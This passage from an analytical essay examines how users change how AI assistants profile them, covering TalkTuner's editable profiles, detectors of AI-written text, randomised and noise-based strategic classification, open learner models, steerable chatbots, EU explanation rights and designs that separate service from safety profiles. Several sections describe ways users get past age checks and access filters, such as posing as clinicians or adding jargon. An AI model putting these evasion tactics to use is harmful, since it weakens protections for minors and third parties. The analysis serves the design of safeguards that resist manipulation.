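Letting users change their profiles can also help with oversight. An auditor has to decide in advance which groups, questions and languages to test. Users ask about whatever they need, so together they cover far more cases. Some of TalkTuner's participants found biased answers by changing an entry in their profile. An audit only in English could easily have missed the mistake about gender that Viégas noticed in Portuguese.

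Users can most easily find differences that are obvious from one pair of answers. For example, anyone who asked TalkTuner about flights to Hawaii under both wealth settings could have seen that something was wrong.

Small average differences are hard for individual users to detect. Suppose an assistant's salary recommendations differ by $360 on average between two profiles, but repeated answers under the same profile vary with a standard deviation of $1,500. A user would need about 140 answers under each profile before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Someone who compares only two answers will mostly see chance variation, and may report a bias that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Collecting reports from many users would help only partly, because people are more likely to report a shocking difference than a boring one.

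Pins can also exaggerate the differences that real groups experience, so a user's discovery is worth checking in a controlled test before anyone relies on it.

Outside auditors also need to be able to use false profiles. The researchers who tested age checks had to pose as children, and a company that blocked every false profile would make such audits much harder. Audits can improve what companies disclose. After OpenAI reviewed a draft of Common Sense Media's findings on missing parental alerts, it explained that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and it updated a help page to say so.

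### When a detector changes what it detects

People who expect a detector may change more than the feature it looks for. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, model this for tools that try to identify text written by AI. Their detector flags a text if one attribute $z_1$, such as the number of stock phrases, exceeds a threshold $\nu$. An author chooses what share $\alpha$ of the work to give to a language model, and how much to edit the resulting draft $m$ into a final text $z$. The author tries to maximise

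$$U = Q(z) - \beta\,\mathbf{1}[z_1 > \nu] - \gamma(1-\alpha) - C(m,z)$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the text, $\beta$ is the penalty for a flag, $\gamma$ is the extra effort of writing everything oneself and $C$ is the effort of editing. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[z_1 > \nu]$ equals 1 if the detector flags the text and 0 otherwise.

Such a detector can lead some authors to use AI more. In an invented example, an author's own arguments are worth 5 and the language model's are worth 8. Her draft contains 2 stock phrases and the model's contains 6, and each phrase lowers the quality by 1. Writing the draft herself takes no extra effort. Removing every stock phrase would take effort worth 4 for her draft and 6.5 for the model's, since most of the effort goes into going through the text, however many phrases it contains.

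| | Author writes alone | Author uses the language model |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 5 − 2 = 3 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Detector flags any stock phrase, with a heavy penalty | 5 − 4 = 1 | 8 − 6.5 = 1.5 |

Consider a user who writes her own text when there is no detector. Once there is one, she has to edit either her own draft or the model's to avoid being flagged. The need for editing was the main drawback of the model's draft, so she switches to it. A harsher penalty wouldn't change her mind, because she never gets flagged.

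The detector can also make texts worse. Suppose the language model's arguments were worth 11 and its stock phrases were harder to remove than before. Without a detector, she would use its draft unedited, with a quality of 5. A more lenient detector allows 2 stock phrases, and getting the draft down to that level would take effort worth 9. She would be left with 11 − 2 − 9 = 0, or at most 2 if she removed them all, so she goes back to her own draft, which passes unedited and has a quality of 3. The detector has discouraged the use of AI, as intended, but readers get a text with a quality of 3 instead of 5.

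Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that detection never increases anyone's use of AI if editing is impossible, or if the attribute it penalises doesn't lower the quality of the text. They also proved that introducing a detector never increases the detected attribute. Anyone who judges the detector by that attribute alone will therefore conclude that it is working or, at worst, having no effect, whatever happens to AI use or quality.

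They looked for the same pattern in the abstracts of computer science papers posted on arXiv between 2013 and 2025. For each of nine three-year periods, they picked the 100 words whose frequency had changed most unexpectedly. Far more style words rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any earlier period, while the change was much smaller for words tied to a topic. Authors may have started to avoid words that sounded like AI, but newer language models may also have used those words less, and the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

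Unlike the authors in this model, ChatGPT's users don't know exactly where the threshold is and can't edit their age. These differences are important, but the model's warning about measurement still applies to age prediction. In the example of a million accounts, the number of flags falls from 135,000 to 81,000 once users can see them. An operator that tracked only this number could report 40 percent fewer suspected minors on its service, even though the number of minors using it hadn't changed.

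## Designs that resist manipulation and designs that permit it

An operator that expects users to change how they appear can make its profiles harder to influence or let users set them as they like. The better choice depends mostly on what the profile is for, and a single profile often serves several purposes.

### Two views of a false entry

Age restrictions mainly affect people who don't want them. A fifteen-year-old who wants adult content will say whatever unlocks it, so an age entry he can edit stops only teenagers who aren't trying to get past it. It may be worse than no restriction, because his parents will assume it works. A false entry can also endanger other people, since a user who poses as a pharmacist to ask about lethal doses may plan to give the drug to someone else. On this view, a profile that protects people must be hard to fake, even if that is a nuisance for honest users.

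The opposite view is that users should be free to edit a profile that only affects how an assistant helps them. They know what they want, live with the results and can change the entry back. The TalkTuner participant who got better answers after setting her gender to male deceived nobody who was entitled to the truth. The model had been giving her worse answers because of a stereotype, and a false entry was her only remedy. If the operator had locked the entry, she would have had to accept worse help for the sake of an accurate record she had never asked for. People do much the same with human experts, such as when they hint to a mechanic that they know about cars.

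Entering a false label can be a reasonable response to a biased assistant, but it helps only users who discover the trick and leaves the bias in place for everyone else. The operator may also later train on her false label.

Both views seem right about the cases they start from. Those cases differ mainly in whether the user and the operator want the same result, and in who is harmed if the entry is false. The views conflict when an assistant uses one entry for two purposes, such as using its estimate of a person's education both to choose its vocabulary and to decide whether to answer. Letting people edit that estimate would reward them for lying, but locking it would leave them no way to correct a mistake that leads to condescending refusals.

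### Hiding, blurring and delaying the profile

The results on secrecy suggest that hiding the profile works best for entries that users never think about and worst for access rules. Hiding the profile harms people the assistant has misclassified, since they can't see the mistake.

An operator can also show less detail in the profile, for example by leaving out the confidence percentage. A user would then have to find several cues at once before seeing any effect. But a woman trying to correct her gender entry would face the same difficulty and might conclude that the assistant was ignoring her.

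Delaying updates to the display slows down trial and error. A user who needs seven attempts to find a threshold can finish in minutes with a live display, but needs a week if the display changes once a day. This helps only if the decision is delayed too. If the assistant releases a dosing table as soon as a message sounds clinical enough, the user can infer from the answer what the delayed display was meant to hide. Delay therefore suits estimates that an operator builds up over weeks, such as the age of an account's owner. However, honest users also have to wait longer for their corrections to take effect.

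### Making the decision partly random

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) describes a design in which the operator publishes a probability of acceptance for each score instead of a threshold. In its simplest example, half of the people have the lower of two possible scores and are unqualified, and the other half have the higher score and are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's utility and moving up to the higher score subtracts 0.5, so under any fixed rule that accepts the higher score, everyone gets in and half of the decisions are wrong.

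Now suppose the operator accepts everyone with the higher score and a random half of those with the lower one. Moving up would raise an unqualified person's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which equals the cost of moving, so they have no reason to do it. The operator wrongly accepts half of the unqualified people, and 75 percent of its decisions are right.

The same idea works in the medical example, where clinicians score above 0.5 and raising a score takes effort worth 5 per point. If the chance of access rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.6, each extra 0.01 of score adds 0.05 to the chance and takes 0.05 in effort, so nobody gains by adding jargon. Braverman and Garg judge rules by their "efficiency", which is the share of correct decisions minus the effort that qualified people spend, averaged over everyone.

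| Rule | Wrong decisions | Effort spent by clinicians, per user | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 20% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.7 | none | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Chance rising from 0.4 to 0.6 | 5% | 0 | 0.95 |

Braverman and Garg proved that for a single score, under fairly mild assumptions about the effort of changing features, at least one of the most efficient possible rules gives nobody a reason to change theirs. Randomness can also improve accuracy when gaming is easy. If raising a score by a full point takes effort worth only 1.25, even the strictest fixed threshold wrongly admits 30 percent of users. Admitting users with a probability that rises from 0 at a score of 0.1 to 1 at a score of 0.9 gets only 20 percent of decisions wrong.

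This design disadvantages people near the boundary. In the table's last row, the assistant randomly refuses a quarter of the clinicians who score between 0.5 and 0.6. Those refused would find this hard to accept, and Braverman and Garg note that the law may require identical applicants to get identical results. For age restrictions, the operator would also have to tell parents that it admits some children at random.

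Assistants have a further problem because users can try again. A layperson who scores 0.45 has a 25 percent chance of access. If the assistant made a new draw for every message, five attempts would raise that to 76 percent. To prevent this, the operator would have to make one draw per person and keep the result, and even then a user could open a second account.

The operator will also be tempted to break its promise, because once nobody is adding jargon, a fixed threshold of 0.5 would classify everyone correctly. If users expect the operator to switch to that threshold, they will start adding jargon again. Braverman and Garg proved that this temptation exists whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one.

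They suggest it may be easier to limit the information the decision-maker receives. In some of their examples, adding noise to people's features made a fixed rule equally accurate for two groups, one of which could manipulate its features more easily than the other, and sometimes made the rule more accurate overall. An operator could try something similar by giving its age model a rough summary of the topics a user discusses instead of the full messages. This approach is untested on a real assistant, and too much noise would make any classifier useless.

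### Relying less on what is easy to fake

An operator can also give less weight to cues that users can easily change. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik have shown why it may help to give such cues even less weight than the data justify.

Suppose again that an assistant estimates expertise from formal writing, with a weight of $\theta$. Users add some formality on purpose, in amounts that vary from person to person and grow with the weight. In an invented example, the average squared error is

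$$E(\theta) = (1-\theta)^2 + 2\,\theta^4$$

The first part of the error comes from discounting an informative cue, and the second comes from differences in how much formality users add. The total error is 1 if the assistant ignores the cue and 2 if it gives the cue full weight, so ignoring formality is better than taking it at face value. The error is lowest, at 0.375, when the weight is 0.5.

A company that retrained on its latest data wouldn't keep the weight at 0.5. After users have responded to that weight, their messages make 0.67 look like the best choice. If the company moves to 0.67, users add more formality, and repeated retraining settles at 0.59, with an error of 0.41. Keeping the better weight takes the same kind of self-restraint as keeping a promise to decide at random. It also leaves real experts somewhat worse off, because the assistant gives them less credit for how they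 write.

The usual alternative is to rely on signals that take more effort to fake, such as how old an account is or when its owner is active. These signals also make it harder for users to correct a wrong classification. A night-shift nurse can easily rewrite a message that made her sound like a teenager, but she can't change her working hours to correct an age model's estimate. The operator also has to watch more of what users do, so people who never tried to game the assistant lose some privacy.

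Outside verification avoids most of these problems because a document or licence number doesn't depend on how someone writes. It is the strongest of these defences against false claims in a chat, though someone can still borrow another person's document or account. It mainly burdens people the classifier got wrong, who must hand over personal data to correct its mistake and may have no remedy if they lack the right documents.

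### What students did with an editable profile

For decades, educational software has let people see and change what it infers about them. A tutoring program estimates what a student knows to choose suitable exercises, and an "open learner model" shows the student this estimate. *Did I Say What I Think I Said* (Bull and Pain, 1995) describes a model in which the student and the system could negotiate the estimate, each defending its own view.

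Thomson and Mitrovic (2010) distinguish hidden, open, editable and negotiable models. Britland, in *Accuracy of a Learner's Edits, to Their Learner Model*, describes a finer classification by the researchers Susan Bull and Judy Kay:

- With an inspectable model, students can look but not change anything.
- With a co-operative model, the student supplies some of the information and the system infers the rest.
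- With a negotiated model, the two discuss any disagreement.
- With a persuasion model, a student who disagrees has to demonstrate the knowledge, usually by answering more questions.
- With an editable model, the student has the final say.

Most of these would work for an assistant's profile too. TalkTuner's read-only display was inspectable, and its pins made it editable.

In *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model*, Mabbott and Bull (2006) gave students tools to edit their profile, persuade the system to change it or negotiate about it. Many were more comfortable letting the system decide than controlling the profile directly. Britland mentions earlier students who thought of the profile as an assessment and regarded editing it as cheating. Users of an assistant may be less likely to see editing that way, since few people think of a chat as an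 assessment.

Britland's own experiment tested how accurately students edit their profiles. Twenty University of Birmingham students, who had all passed a first-year course in C programming, answered multiple-choice questions on up to six topics. The program then showed them statements about what they believed, each rated on a five-point scale from "believe" to "not believe", and let them change the ratings freely. Without telling them, it also planted two errors in each profile. One replaced a correct belief with a misconception, and the other did the reverse.

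Fifteen of the twenty students at least partly corrected the planted misconception, and eight of them moved it all the way to the other end of the scale. None of the twenty changed the undeserved credit that had also been planted. Fifteen students ended up with profiles that overstated the understanding in their answers. On average, the answers showed an understanding of 2.15 of the six topics, but the edited profiles showed 3.85. The planted credit accounted for part of that increase. One student whose answers showed an understanding of only one topic ended up with a profile that showed five.

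The students weren't necessarily lying. The undeserved credit was a correct statement about C, so many may have recognised it as true and assumed they had already known it. Seventeen of them also opened the reading material next to the profile, and some said they had changed their profile to reflect what they had just learned. The result also had no consequences for them, because the session was a one-off and the program didn't use the profile to teach them. Some may have edited carelessly or tried to impress the researcher.

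Whatever the students' motives, they were much better at removing errors that made them look worse than errors that made them look better. Free editing is therefore likely to push estimates of expertise or education upwards, even among users who aren't trying to gain anything. Free editing is safer for gender, where neither value is more flattering.

Persuasion might work better for expertise. A medical assistant could ask anyone who objects to "layperson" five clinical questions with four options each. Someone who guessed would get them all right about once in a thousand attempts, while a clinician would need only a minute or two. But another chatbot could answer the questions in seconds, so the quiz would guard well against honest overconfidence and poorly against deliberate gaming. It also couldn't settle a dispute about age, gender or wealth, which a quiz can't test.

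### Asking users what they want

Users have much less reason to enter false information about themselves if they can ask directly for the treatment they want. A control labelled "more detail" would have let the TalkTuner participants who got longer answers by pinning "male" request them without making any claim about who they were.

Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Google, built controls of this kind in *Steerable Chatbots*. They steered the activations of Gemma 2 9B along preferences such as "budget" to "luxury", rather than attributes of the user. They compared an ordinary chatbot, which users could influence only through their messages, with three versions that set the steering strength in different ways. One had a slider, another asked users to choose between pairs of answers before the conversation started, and the third adjusted itself according to how satisfied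 users sounded.

Fourteen people used all four chatbots for everyday tasks such as choosing a gift or planning a holiday. They had already rated their own preferences from 1 to 10, so the team could check how well the answers matched their preferences.

| Chatbot | Correlation between stated preference and answers | Participants who rated it their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages only | 0.11 | 0 |
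| Slider | 0.46 | 6 |
| Choosing between pairs of answers | 0.59 | 3 |
| Adjusting to the user's reactions | 0.26 | 5 |

The correlations for the ordinary chatbot and the self-adjusting one were not statistically significant. Participants also didn't report significantly more satisfaction or control with any of the new versions than with the ordinary chatbot. With so few people and a fairly basic chatbot as the comparison, the study gives only modest support for sliders. In one of the failures, a participant's choices led the system to settle on cheap gifts, and the participant had to keep asking for expensive ones.

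The interviews are more relevant to gaming. One participant used the slider to get luxury gifts without mentioning that preference in the chat. Another disliked the version that displayed what it had learned, because "it felt judgy". People may object less to a control that adjusts the answer than to being shown what the chatbot has concluded about them. Several participants also wanted to correct what the chatbot had learned, and one wanted separate settings for work and private life.

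Direct settings don't help people who don't know their answers are worse. The user whom TalkTuner wrongly told that there were no direct flights to Hawaii would have been unlikely to look for a setting called "mention direct flights". A slider also needs a starting position, and if the assistant chooses it by guessing the user's wealth, people who never move the slider get the same stereotyped answers as before.

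A display could also describe the assistant's behaviour instead of its view of the user. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested such a display in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. It showed traits of the chatbot such as empathy and sycophancy, measured from its activations. In a randomised study of 246 people, those who saw the display predicted and judged the chatbot's behaviour better, by about a third of a standard deviation. A version that changed during the conversation worked better than a fixed one.

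An assistant could similarly show "simplified explanation" where TalkTuner would have shown "some schooling". A user who didn't want a simplified explanation could then ask for a different one without pretending to be someone else. But people may not act on such information. In *Neural Transparency*, an earlier study by the same team (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), people designed their own chatbots. A similar display increased their trust but didn't change how they revised their designs.

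### Making the attribute irrelevant

The best response to unjustified differences in answers is to remove the attribute's influence, as suggested earlier for education. This protects users who never open the display and removes the conflict between accuracy and good treatment. Most of the work falls to the operator, which has to find the differences and train the model not to produce them. It could start by asking the same questions under opposite pins, but it would also need to test real conversations, since pins can exaggerate the differences.

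Deleting an entry from the display doesn't prevent the model from inferring the attribute and acting on it, and users would lose their means of noticing. Training away the effect of an attribute may not be enough either, because the topics a user has discussed can still change the answers.

Few people would want an assistant to ignore everything about them. Martin Wattenberg, whom Weaver quotes, compares using an assistant to talking to another human, and nobody expects a human to make no assumptions. A doctor adjusts a dose to the patient's age, and a teacher adjusts an explanation to the pupil. When an attribute matters, the assistant can ask for it and explain why. Users then have to answer an extra question, but they have good reason to answer truthfully, since a false answer about their age, for example, would get them the wrong dose.

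### The right to an explanation

European Union law limits how far an operator can rely on secrecy. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was good, but declined to explain further because its method was a trade secret.

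The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, in a customer's favour. People subject to an automated decision have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so the company can't just hand over a complex formula. For a credit profile, it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. The court added that the customer's general right to see her data could give her access to the credit profile itself.

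Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria couldn't keep its general rule that trade secrets outweigh the right of access, because the Court of Justice of the European Union requires the authority or court to weigh the interests in each case.

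This right to an explanation covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An assistant's choice of vocabulary would almost certainly not qualify. An automated refusal of credit qualifies, and an automated refusal of important medical information might, though the ruling doesn't address assistants. The general right of access is broader and could cover a stored profile even if it leads to no such decision. It is less clear how that right would apply to an estimate that exists only in a model's activations during a conversation.

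Explaining what would have changed a decision can also show people how to game the system. If the medical assistant told a refused layperson that more clinical vocabulary would have unlocked the table, it would give away most of its rule. A professional registration would be hard to fake even if the assistant told the layperson that having one would have unlocked the table. An operator that may have to explain its decisions therefore has good reason to base them on evidence that stays reliable once people know what it is.

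### Separate profiles for service and safety

An operator can avoid much of the conflict between user control and resistance to manipulation by keeping two profiles. The service profile affects tone, detail and recommendations, and the user can edit it without giving a reason. The safety profile contains only the facts used to decide access, such as whether the user is an adult, and changes only in response to evidence. A father who sets his service profile to "child" to get a simple explanation of fractions would then keep his adult access. A fifteen-year-old could set the vocabulary to "adult" and still get the protections for teenagers.

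The separation has to be technical as well as visual. Pins like TalkTuner's change the activations that a safety probe reads, so the operator should estimate the safety profile in a separate run of the model without the pins. A service setting might also weaken refusals directly. For example, pinning "clinician" to get a more technical style may make the model more willing to give doses, whatever the safety profile contains, so the operator would also need to check the finished answer against that profile before releasing it.

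This arrangement costs more to run, and users may be puzzled to see themselves classified as adults in one place and possible minors in another. It also doesn't make the safety estimate more accurate, so people it misclassifies still need a way to appeal. But operators no longer have to police harmless changes to the service profile, and users can experiment with it without affecting a safeguard.

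The table applies these designs to the main uses of a profile. It separates advice about taste from advice about facts, because a user's preferences should affect only advice about taste.

| Use | Suitable design | What users can see and change | Remaining cost and who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and level of explanation | Service profile with free editing and direct settings such as "more detail" | Everything | Users who overrate their knowledge may get answers they can't follow |
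| Advice on matters of taste, such as gifts or travel | Service profile with direct preference settings | Everything, including the starting position of each setting | Users who never change a setting still depend on the assistant's guesses |
| Advice on matters of fact, such as legal rights or symptoms | No influence from irrelevant attributes, and a direct question when an attribute matters | Any personal details that affected the answer | The operator pays for testing, and users answer more questions |
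| Age protection | Safety profile based on signals that are hard to fake, with outside verification on appeal | The result, the main reasons and how to appeal, but no editing | Misclassified adults must verify their age, and some minors still get through |
| Access to risky help, such as dosing tables | Safety profile based on outside evidence of profession, and a check of the finished answer | The reason for a refusal and what evidence would change it | Professionals without accepted evidence lose access or have to wait |
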